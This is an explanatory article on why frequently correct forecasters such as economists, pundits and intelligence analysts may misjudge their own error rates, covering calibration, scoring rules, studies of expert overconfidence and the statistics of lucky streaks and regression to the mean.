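# Why forecasters and commentators who are often right may misjudge their own error rates

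## Being right often and knowing how often you are wrong

When economists, intelligence analysts, political commentators and futurists forecast in public, they say what they expect to happen and state or imply how sure they are. Predicting correctly and judging how likely one's predictions are to be right are separate skills. An economist can predict inflation correctly more often than most colleagues and still be wrong far more often than he or she expected.

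A person's *track record* is all of their past forecasts and the outcomes, including forecasts nobody remembers. The *hit rate* is the share of those forecasts that came true, and the error rate is the share that didn't. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. *Overconfidence*, used without a qualifier, means stated or implied confidence that exceeds the hit rate.

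Being right often could make people better or worse at knowing their own error rate. Someone who knows a subject well may also know the limits of that knowledge. But a person who is used to being right has had less practice at being wrong, and success may raise confidence faster than accuracy. Choosing between these possibilities requires measurement, and the most common measure of forecasting skill is rather bad for this purpose.

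### Checking confidence against results

To check calibration, researchers need forecasts stated as numerical probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 such forecasts, made by 2,860 people over three years in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They measured a person's confidence in each forecast as the probability given to the outcome that person thought most likely, and counted the forecast as a hit if that outcome occurred. They then grouped forecasts of similar confidence and calculated how often each group was right.

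A *calibration curve* is a graph with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of predictions that came true up the side. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. A point below the diagonal means that people were more confident than their results justified.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster gave rain a chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When the forecaster gave 80% or more, it rained only half the time. In the three classes in between, it rained 10%, 29% and 40% of the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecaster had some skill, but nearly all the probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

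A forecaster can be well calibrated with very little skill. Moore and colleagues imagine a city where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who says 50% every morning. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan around the weather, because the forecasts lack *resolution* (also called "discrimination"), the ability to tell the occasions when something will happen from those when it won't.

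For quantities, such as next year's growth rate, forecasters can give a range instead of a probability. A *90% interval* is a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the true value. A calibrated forecaster should miss about ten times in a hundred such ranges. Zero misses would mean that the ranges were too wide.

### Forecasters A and B

Suppose forecaster A makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, with 99% confidence in each, and gets 90 right. A expected one error but made ten. Forecaster B answers the same questions with 70% confidence in each and gets 70 right, making the 30 errors B expected. Someone making a decision should prefer A's predictions, unless the decision depends on how many of the next 100 predictions will be wrong, which B estimates more accurately.

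The usual way to put one number on such a record is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version also adds the squared gap for the opposite event, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures here.) A has 90 gaps of 0.01 and ten of 0.99:

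(90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.99²) / 100 = 0.0981

B has 70 gaps of 0.3 and 30 of 0.7:

(70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21

A wins easily. Had A said 90% instead of 99% on the same calls, the score would have been 0.09. A's overconfidence therefore worsened the score by 0.0081, which equals (0.99 − 0.90)². More generally, *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the calibration part of the score as the difference in score between the forecasts as issued and the same forecasts after recalibration.

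The rest of the score has its own structure. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the split that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the event's overall frequency as the probability, so it depends only on the questions. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall frequency, and higher values are better.

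Suppose half of the 100 events happen, and A and B each answer "yes" half the time and are as accurate when they answer "yes" as when they answer "no". Uncertainty is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both. Events happen 90% of the time after A answers "yes" and 10% of the time after A answers "no". Both rates differ from the overall rate of 50% by 0.4, so A's resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. B's rates differ from it by only 0.2, so B's resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

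| | A as issued | A, had A said 90% | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors expected | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Errors made | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.0081 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0981 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.611 |

A's advantage in resolution is about fifteen times the penalty for miscalibration, so a ranking by Brier score can put A far above B without showing that A makes ten times the expected number of errors.

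Merkle and Hartman warn that when a commentator's calls cover mixed topics, the split depends on which answer counts as "the event". If the event is "the call came true", A and B both have a resolution of zero, and A's lead shows up in the uncertainty term instead. A's miscalibration happens to be 0.0081 under either coding, but on real mixed questions it can change too.

Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but cannot improve resolution. Anyone who has A's full record can read "99%" as "90%" and lose nothing, but relabelling B's forecasts won't give B another 20 hits. This is a decent argument for tolerating A's overconfidence, but it assumes that the user has the record and that A's hit rate will hold. Someone who hears A once on television has only the 99% to go on, and so does A, who presumably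 makes plans based on it.

The fault looks larger on the *logarithmic score*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A's false certainty raises this score by 44%, from 0.325 to 0.470, compared with 9% for the Brier score. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), the score added up over a record measures how likely the forecaster's probabilities made everything that occurred, if the outcomes are independent. A's 90 hits and ten misses are about 1.9 million times as likely if each call has a 90% chance of being right as if each has a 99% chance.

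The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge sharply as forecasts approach certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. If A had said 100% every time, A's Brier score would have been 0.10, still less than half of B's. Even at 99.9%, A would have fallen behind B on the logarithmic score, at 0.692 to 0.611.

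Both scores are *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Brier wanted this because he had seen forecasters game the scoring, and he warned that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". Doing so does worsen the Brier score, but only by 0.01 on average for a forecaster with a 90% hit rate.

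So the choice of score is partly a judgment about how much overconfidence matters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the logarithmic score when forecasts are used for an alarm and false confidence could endanger lives, and finds the Brier score suitable when the stakes are lower. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

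### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished three in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes five of ten quiz answers were right when three were. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking you are better than others, like a student who expects the top mark when half the class scored higher. *Overprecision* is being too certain that your answer is right, and it shows up as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme.

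A overestimates, expecting 99 hits and getting 90, and A's probabilities are also too extreme. On yes-or-no questions these two errors always occur together, because being too sure of each answer means expecting too many hits. Moore and Healy consider this a real problem for the older research, since about 74% of studies of overestimation measured confidence item by item. A may not be overplacing at all, because if A claims to be better than B, A is correct.

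Moore and Healy then measured all three errors in the same people. They gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, ranging from easy to hard. The students assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more for honest, accurate estimates.

On hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but placed themselves too low relative to others by 1.36 points. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves, ranking themselves too high relative to others, by 0.48 points. The hard–easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64, so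 anyone who infers one from the other will often get the direction wrong.

Overprecision, by contrast, did not reverse. From each student's probabilities, Moore and Healy took the range of scores closest to a 90% interval. Students were 90.5% confident in these ranges on average, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. That rate was 55.1% for estimates made before students had seen the quiz and 85.6% for those made just after taking it, so information helped a good deal. But confidence stayed above accuracy at every level of difficulty and in every round, even though students got their results after each quiz.

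In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) used three experiments to study why people's ranges are too narrow, asking about everyday quantities such as commuting times, house prices and temperatures. People had a fair sense of how much commuting times vary from one worker to the next. They also knew that their whole picture might be wrong, for instance because they had put the typical commute too high, but they did not widen their estimates enough to allow for this. If this explanation is right, a forecaster can sincerely admit to not knowing much and still publish ranges that are far too narrow.

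Forecasters who are modest about how they rank against others can still be overconfident in their forecasts. In the second year of the intelligence tournament, Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to place their expertise on each question in one of five equal groups, relative to the others who answered it. Their placements averaged 2.44, below the 3 that accurate placements would have averaged. Yet overall, the same forecasters were slightly too sure that their forecasts were correct.

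### When the forecaster gives no number

Most commentators never state a probability. In *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, Metaxas and Leigh (2013) looked for predictions that events could prove wrong in 32 hours of two Australian political talk shows from the months before the 2007 and 2010 elections. They found 20, about one every 96 minutes, and judged 13 correct. On one of the shows, six of the 15 predictions were about when the prime minister would call the election. The 65% hit rate doesn't measure calibration, because nobody had said how sure they were.

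The political scientist Philip Tetlock, who has long studied expert forecasts, told Big Think that the track records of famous pundits are almost unknown because they say that something "could" happen. "Could" can mean any probability, from that of an asteroid strike tomorrow to that of the sunrise.

Vague wording protects forecasters from being marked wrong, but there are more respectable reasons to use it. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) reports that writers of political forecasts said numbers suggest false precision and tightly defined events leave out much of what they mean to say. Audiences also influence the wording. Charlie Cook, founder of the US election newsletter Cook Political Report, told Newsday in 2024 that most people do not really understand probabilities and want a definite answer.

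Researchers can still estimate calibration from forecasts expressed in words. Lehner and colleagues extracted 237 forecast events from 14 published documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. Several readers estimated the probability that the text implied for each event, setting aside their own opinions. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether each event had happened. For the 187 events whose outcomes they could determine, the calibration curve was an average of 11 percentage points away from perfect calibration.

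Inferring probabilities from words can probably expose gross overconfidence, but it could not reliably tell A from an honest forecaster who says 90%. Readers may take "likely" alone to mean anything from 30% to 80%. The three people who read every document inferred average probabilities ranging from 62% to 71%, a nine-point spread, as large as A's overconfidence. Averaging over readers makes the figure more stable, but it still measures what readers understood, not what the writer believed.

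Coarser schemes have the same problem. A Hamilton College study graded 472 predictions made by 26 American commentators and politicians in 2007 and 2008. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that the students coded the wording of each prediction from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 (absolutely will happen). A five-point scale can't distinguish 90% confidence from 99%. A commentator who flatly says that a party will win has in one sense claimed 100% confidence, but few people mean such statements that literally.

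Bets are firmer evidence of how confident someone is. Someone who stakes $90 to win $10 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 90%, so a person who takes that bet for the money presumably thinks the chance is at least that high. This gives only a lower bound, and people also bet for fun or for show. Numerical ranges require less guesswork, because the true value either falls inside the range or doesn't, but only if the forecaster has said how often the range should contain it. Otherwise, "growth of between 1% and 3%" could be a 50% interval or a 95% one.

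## How well people who forecast for a living know their own error rates

Commentators rarely put a number on a prediction unless asked, so Tetlock asked experts to do so for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over almost 20 years, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Bold, Confident and WRONG* (2016). The forecasts covered economics, politics, military strategy, financial markets and other fields.

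### Political experts

Each question offered three possible outcomes, according to the summary in jasoncollins.blog's *Expert Political judgment*. For example, a government could lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. GDP growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so ratings of 6, 3 and 1 meant 60%, 30% and 10%. Tetlock then scored the experts separately on calibration and on discrimination (or resolution).

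Moore and colleagues report that the experts' confidence exceeded their hit rate by an average of 12 percentage points. An expert with that gap who expects to be right 70 times in 100 is right 58 times. The gap was over 20 points for long-range forecasts in the expert's own field, and about 3 points for short-range forecasts outside it. A review of earlier research on confidence, little of which involved forecasting, found an average gap of 9 points.

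The experts may have known their error rate least well on the subjects they knew best, but the two extreme figures are not enough to establish this. They differ in time horizon as well as field, and long-range forecasts are presumably harder whoever makes them. There is other evidence that the field mattered. Tetlock's experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, so any extra confidence they had there was unjustified. Tetlock wrote, in a passage quoted by the blog Bayesian Investor, that beyond a minimum, expertise in world politics "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence".

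The experts, who averaged 12 years' experience, barely outperformed the strategy of giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance, which is perfectly calibrated but takes no skill. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so they had some skill. Years of experience made no difference to their scores, but style of thinking did. Those Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, had better calibration and discrimination than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

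Specialists did better in a later analysis by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, which re-examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Expertise helped on some topics, and accuracy fell faster over time on topics where expertise had not helped with shorter-range forecasts. The experts' advantage depended partly on which events happened to occur. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

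The 12-point gap also reflects the conditions under which Tetlock's experts worked. Moore and colleagues note that the experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in using probabilities, practice and, perhaps most importantly, prompt and clear feedback. Forecasters in the intelligence tournament had feedback, practice and modest rewards, and some had training. Their confidence exceeded their hit rate by only about two points overall, and by about four among those who worked alone without training. It probably also helped that most of their questions resolved within a year.

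### Economists who give odds on ranges

Economists provide a better test in some ways, because many of them forecast the same quantities every few months and soon see the official figures. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey, has collected forecasts since 1968 from people who make them as part of their job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it. For some variables, including output growth and inflation, the economists give a best guess and also assign a probability to each range of possible values listed on the form.

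An economist might assign a 50% chance to growth of 2% to 3% next year, a 20% chance to each neighbouring range (1% to 2% and 3% to 4%), and a 5% chance to each of the next ranges out. The economist's favoured range is 2% to 3%, with 50% confidence, so growth of 2.4% is a hit and growth of 1.7% is a miss. One miss is very weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a calibrated economist with 50% confidence misses half the time.

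In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Sandy Campbell and Don Moore compared confidence with results in 16,559 forecasts from the survey. The economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, The Irish Times reported in *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the logarithmic score gives each of those misses an infinite penalty.

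Campbell and Moore explored one half of the data, tested their findings on the other half, and gave priority to results that held in both, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance pattern. They also found little optimistic bias, according to the abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Some economists guessed too high and others too low, but they shared a tendency toward overprecision, or being too sure that their forecasts were accurate, which can affect pessimists as much as optimists.

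More experienced forecasters picked the correct range more often than less experienced ones, but they were also more confident, so they were no better at judging how often they would be wrong. Experience itself may not explain these differences, since economists who forecast well or sound confident may stay in the job longer.

### A second reading of the same survey

Marco Del Negro and two other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a more mixed picture in the same survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. They estimated a full probability curve from each respondent's answers, rather than looking only at the favoured range, and calculated its *variance*, the average squared distance from the centre implied by the respondent's own probabilities. They divided the squared forecast error by that variance. The ratio should average one, and a higher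 average means that errors were larger than the respondents had allowed for.

In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro compares economists' squared errors with the squared errors their own forecasts implied. For forecasts made between one and two years ahead, the average ratio was between two and four for both growth and inflation, which means errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists implied. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval from an economist with a ratio in that range would contain the true value between 59% and 76% of the time.

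For forecasts less than a year ahead, the estimated ratio was below one, which means the economists were underconfident. Their forecasts were somewhat better than they thought. By the last quarter of a year, most of that year's growth has already happened, and economists apparently leave more room for surprises than they need.

The long-range result is less certain than the thousands of survey answers might suggest. Nearly all forecasters miss an unexpected recession together, so 41 years of data contain only about 41 separate tests of next year's growth. Del Negro's error bars, which allow for this, exclude a ratio of one for growth only when forecasts are more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, they include one at every horizon, so the data are compatible with no overconfidence about inflation. The general pattern held without the Covid period, but the size of the long-range overconfidence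 depended on which years the researchers included.

The economists also disagreed greatly about how uncertain the future was. When forecasting next year's growth, the most confident had a standard deviation below one percentage point in most years, while the least confident often had one above two. An innocent explanation is that some economists may have better information than others, in which case they should be surer of their forecasts and also make smaller errors.

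In *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro tested whether economists' errors rise in proportion to the uncertainty they report. A coefficient of one means that an economist who reports 50% more uncertainty makes errors 50% larger, and zero means that reported uncertainty is unrelated to the size of the errors. For forecasts more than five quarters ahead, the estimates for growth were small and not distinguishable from zero, and those for inflation were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. At three quarters or less, the estimates for both growth and inflation were compatible with one.

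An economist who sounds unusually sure about growth two years from now is no more likely to be close than one who sounds unsure. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro find this in *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, both when comparing forecasters with one another and when following them over time. The comparison over time shows that economists do not see unusually uncertain periods coming, though they seem to recognize one once they are in it.

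### Why the two analyses differ

Campbell and Moore count hits, while Del Negro and his coauthors measure how far the forecast was from the truth. If we treat each of the imaginary economist's ranges as its midpoint, the forecast's variance is 0.8. Growth of 1.7% gives a squared error of 0.64, or 0.8 times the variance, so the error was a little smaller than the economist had allowed for. Growth of 4.3% gives a squared error of 3.24, about four times the variance. Campbell and Moore's method counts both results as misses.

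Each method has a weakness. A few very large errors can dominate an average of squared errors. If nine of an economist's forecasts have a ratio of 0.5 and the tenth has a ratio of 30, the average is about 3.5, even though the economist was too cautious nine times out of ten. Counting hits avoids this problem, but the gap between confidence and accuracy then depends on the width of the ranges. An economist whose probabilities form a bell curve centred on the favoured range might be 53% confident and right 23% of the time. With ranges a quarter as wide, the same economist would be 14% confident and right 6% of the time, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 8 without any change in the economist's beliefs or errors.

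The same bell curve allows a rough comparison of the two results. For forecasts made with 53% confidence to be right only 23% of the time, errors would have to be about 2.5 times as large as the forecaster allowed for, or a variance ratio of about six. A ratio of two to four would give a hit rate between 28% and 39%. Campbell and Moore's figure is worse than this, even though it pools forecasts and the underconfidence Del Negro found at short range should have narrowed the pooled gap.

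The difference in method therefore doesn't seem to account for the whole disagreement. The years differ, since Campbell and Moore's data go back to 1968, and the choice of variables may differ too. Del Negro also notes that turning the ranges into a probability curve with a common standard curve, instead of his team's more flexible method, changes the results a lot, especially at long horizons. Both analyses indicate that economists are too sure of their forecasts of growth more than a year and a half ahead. For forecasts of the next few months, an economist's stated uncertainty may be about right or even too large, so the 30-point gap is a poor guide to those forecasts.

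### Why economists may not learn their own error rate

*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) compares economists who answer the survey four times a year with participants in laboratory forecasting experiments, who can see a complete list of their past errors on the screen. The economists have no such list and plausibly do not know how large their typical error is. They could compile one, but seeing each quarter's figure come in does not by itself show them how often their 90% intervals have missed.

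Another explanation is that economists trust their own information too much. Researchers can look for this without using stated probabilities by studying how forecasts change. If economists gave new information the right weight, the direction of a revision would not predict the direction of the later error. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revise too much, so when they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to fall short of the new figure. The paper also reports a mixture of overreaction and underreaction to public news, and shows that overconfidence in one's own information could produce both patterns.

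*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) uses the public information available to the survey's participants to break down their forecast revisions. It attributes excessive revisions to overconfidence in private information, which could include an economist's own model, contacts or judgment. The evidence is indirect, because forecasters may also revise too much for strategic reasons, such as wanting to stand out from others. Still, the explanation fits the finding that experience raises both accuracy and confidence, if experienced economists have better private information and overrate it as much as junior economists do.

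Averages can also hide individual error. Weitz and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, compared growth forecasts from the professional survey with forecasts from a survey of company finance chiefs. The finance chiefs disagreed with one another about three times as much and made larger individual errors, but their average forecast was about as accurate as the professionals' average because much of their error was particular to each person and cancelled out. Doubling the number of people in the average reduced its error by about 11%, although shared errors limited the improvement. The study measured accuracy rather than calibration, but its results mean that a good *consensus forecast*, the average of informed people's forecasts, gives everyone, including the contributors themselves, only weak evidence that any one contributor is reliable.

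Most of what financial institutions publish for clients does not allow even this kind of analysis. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and the International Monetary Fund, and a second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% of the outlooks named the event that later moved markets. Banks' year-end targets for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, implied gains in 2022, but the index fell 19%. Their targets for 2023 were too low, as the index rose 24%.

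Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she has an interest in the matter, but it is easy to check her main complaint that the outlooks give no odds or deadlines. Without odds, the 16% figure cannot show overconfidence, and in December neither a bank nor its clients can compare the bank's errors with those it expected to make.

### What experts gain over novices

Even if economists and political experts judge their own error rates badly, they may still judge them better than other people do. Testing this requires asking experts and non-experts the same questions. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv did so in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Both groups answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, giving a 90% interval for each answer. The researchers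 instructed them to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the correct answer.

Each group was expert on half of the questions and novice on the other half, so a general difference between the groups, such as age or education, would not look like an effect of expertise. Half of the questions asked for a percentage and half asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates enrolled.

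| | Experts | Novices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% intervals that contained the truth, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| 90% intervals that contained the truth, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| What other students expected, percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

The experts did know more than the novices, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth on both types of question. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower intervals, so these contained the truth no more often. Someone whose typical error is half as large as a novice's, and whose intervals are half as wide, will miss as often as the novice. Experts' greater knowledge would improve their hit rate only if they narrowed their intervals by a smaller proportion than their errors shrank.

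On the quantity questions, the experts' intervals were not reliably narrower than the students', and they contained the correct answer modestly more often. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this is an exception. The correct answers to the IT quantity questions averaged more than 27 billion, and they think the students had trouble making their intervals wide enough for numbers that large. The experts still missed more than half the time, though they had said they would miss one time in ten.

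These questions were about existing facts, which the participants did not estimate for a living. McKenzie and colleagues also review research on professionals doing something closer to their own work, and the numbers are similar. When currency experts and well-informed novices predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead, their 90% intervals contained the true rate between 40% and 56% of the time. The two groups did equally badly on this measure, although the experts' single best guesses tended to be better. Professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave intervals that should have contained 90% or 95% of the answers but contained only 40% to 60%. *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, 2005) reports that German stock market forecasters were also badly overconfident as a group.

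Professional auditors did much better. When they estimated account balances, their 98% intervals contained the true figure 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. The researchers had trained them in detail to state probabilities and let them revise their answers, and the study had no novices for comparison, so auditing expertise may not explain the result.

Other people underestimate how often experts miss. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to 136 more students and asked how the two groups had done. The students correctly guessed that experts' intervals would be narrower and better centred, and they came fairly close on novices' hit rate. But they expected experts' intervals to contain the truth 75% of the time, when the real figure was 44%. They made much the same mistake about their fellow students, expecting them to be right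 73% of the time about their own university.

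## What a run of correct forecasts proves

A good record is consistent with a wide range of error rates, even when the forecaster remembers every forecast and grades each one honestly, so past results may not correct a forecaster's overconfidence.

### How much a perfect record rules out

Suppose a forecaster has made 30 yes-or-no predictions and all of them came true. Someone who is wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance of doing this (0.95³⁰), so the record would not be very surprising. The chance falls to 5% for someone who is wrong 9.5% of the time, and to about one in 800 for someone who is wrong 20% of the time.

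By convention, statisticians rule out error rates that would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. After n hits and no misses, the highest error rate p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If all n of a forecaster's forecasts were correct, the upper limit on the error rate p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This limit is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3.

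| Straight hits | Highest error rate not ruled out | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Forecaster A, who was 99% confident in every call, would have needed 299 correct forecasts in a row to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The Australian talk shows that Metaxas and Leigh studied had one checkable prediction every 96 minutes, so all the guests together would need about 478 hours of television to make 299. Even a forecaster whose error rate really is 1% has only a 5% chance of making 299 predictions without a miss.

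The limit is a worst case rather than a best guess. If every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next forecast is wrong at 1/(n + 2) after n correct forecasts in a row, or about 3% after 30. Someone who knows that most forecasters in the field are wrong 40% of the time should expect a higher chance of error.

### Forecasts that stand or fall together

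The 3/n limit also assumes that each forecast is a separate test. An economist who believes in January that inflation will fall may also forecast lower interest rates, higher bond prices, cheaper mortgages and smaller pay rises. If inflation does fall, most of these forecasts will probably come true together. In the extreme case, 30 forecasts rest on three such views, and the ten forecasts from each view either all come true or all fail. The 30 hits then count as only three tests, and the error rate could still be as high as 63%.

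For less extreme cases, statisticians use a standard formula. If the results of any two forecasts have correlation ρ, then n forecasts provide about as much information on the hit rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 forecasts are equivalent to 4.4 independent ones and 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and the equivalent number never exceeds five, however many forecasts the economist adds.

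In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver correctly predicted the presidential winner in all 50 US states. Fifty independent correct forecasts would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 6%. But state polls tend to err in the same direction, so one national polling error could have made his forecasts wrong in several close states at once.

On the Freakonomics podcast, Tetlock gave the example of a forecaster who predicted every year that Hosni Mubarak would still be president of Egypt. Mubarak took office in late 1981 and fell in early 2011, so this forecaster would have been right 29 years in a row, from 1982 to 2010, and then wrong. That record is good evidence that the regime was stable, but almost no evidence that the forecaster would predict its fall.

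A forecaster who never changes their view can also be right in some years and wrong in others. Gail Fosler of The Conference Board, a business research group, topped The Wall Street Journal's ranking of economic forecasters in two years and later came last. Big Think reports that the Journal attributed this to Fosler's consistently bullish outlook. *Evaluating Wall Street Journal Survey Forecasters* (2002), by Eisenbeis, Waggoner and Zha of the Atlanta Fed, proposed ranking the Journal's economists on all the variables they forecast jointly, allowing for the fact that some variables move together.

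### Picking the winner afterwards

Suppose 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one person does it, and there is a 62% chance that at least one does. That person becomes known. The calculation above, applied to that person's record, gives an upper limit of 26% for an error rate that is really 50%. The limit is too low because the calculation assumes that someone chose the forecaster before seeing the results.

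How much a run of correct forecasts proves depends on how many people were guessing. If each forecast is as easy to get right by luck as a coin flip, a forecaster chosen in advance needs five correct forecasts in a row to rule out chance at the 5% level, but the best of 1,000 forecasters needs 15. Lucky forecasters can't distinguish luck from skill any better than their audience can, because ten correct guesses look the same to the person who made them either way.

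Lists of successful forecasters work much like the coin example. The editors of Business Insider's *Oracles of Wall Street 2024* (2024) gave most weight to calls that were both accurate and against the consensus. Investopedia's *These Economists Nailed Their 2025 Forecast* (2026) describes how staff went through a year of forecasts in the Journal's survey, found one team that had been close, and asked it about 2026. Both articles may feature skilled people, but with many forecasters to choose from, somebody would have been close anyway.

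The same selection can happen within one person's record. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. He said she talked a lot about the two times in 15 years that she was right, and he had to remind her of the other 13.

The best way to check whether forecasters were just lucky is to see whether they stay accurate after being selected for their accuracy. The most accurate participants in the intelligence tournament, whom Tetlock's team called "superforecasters", mostly did. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. The organizers put them into teams together, which may have helped, but chance alone would not produce a correlation that high.

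### Regression toward the mean

When luck plays a part in results, an extreme result, good or bad, tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This is *regression toward the mean*. If results are equally spread out in both periods, the best simple estimate is

expected next result = average + r × (this result − average)

where r is the correlation between people's results in the two periods. If r is 1, people repeat their results exactly. If r is 0, past results are worthless and everyone should expect the average.

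Suppose analysts' true hit rates average 60%, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of five percentage points, and each analyst makes 25 forecasts. Luck then adds a standard deviation of about ten points to the observed hit rates, and r is only about 0.21. An analyst who gets 21 of 25 right has a hit rate of 84%, and should expect

60% + 0.21 × (84% − 60%) ≈ 65%

next time. So the error rate to plan for is 35%, more than twice the 16% in the record. With 400 forecasts each, r would be about 0.81, and past results would be a much better guide.

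An analyst who takes the 84% at face value will be overconfident by about 19 points, even without vanity or a bad memory. An analyst with ten hits out of 25 who makes the same mistake will be underconfident, expecting 40% accuracy when the better estimate is about 56%. If analysts with bad runs drop out of public view, those who remain will mostly be overconfident. Regression to the mean presumably also explains part of the fall in analysts' accuracy after a run of success.

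Some forecasters moved a long way in the Journal's rankings from one year to the next. Arun Raha of the manufacturer Eaton came 23rd of 52 for 2011 and first of 48 for 2012, according to Big Think. The forecaster in last place for 2011 rose to 17th for 2012. These two cases were picked for their contrast, so they can't measure r, but a low r would produce swings like these.

### Why a bold hit can point to poor judgment

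Regression to the mean applies to economic evidence as well as to forecasters' records. Startling news is usually partly noise, so a good forecaster discounts it. The business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang use this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability.

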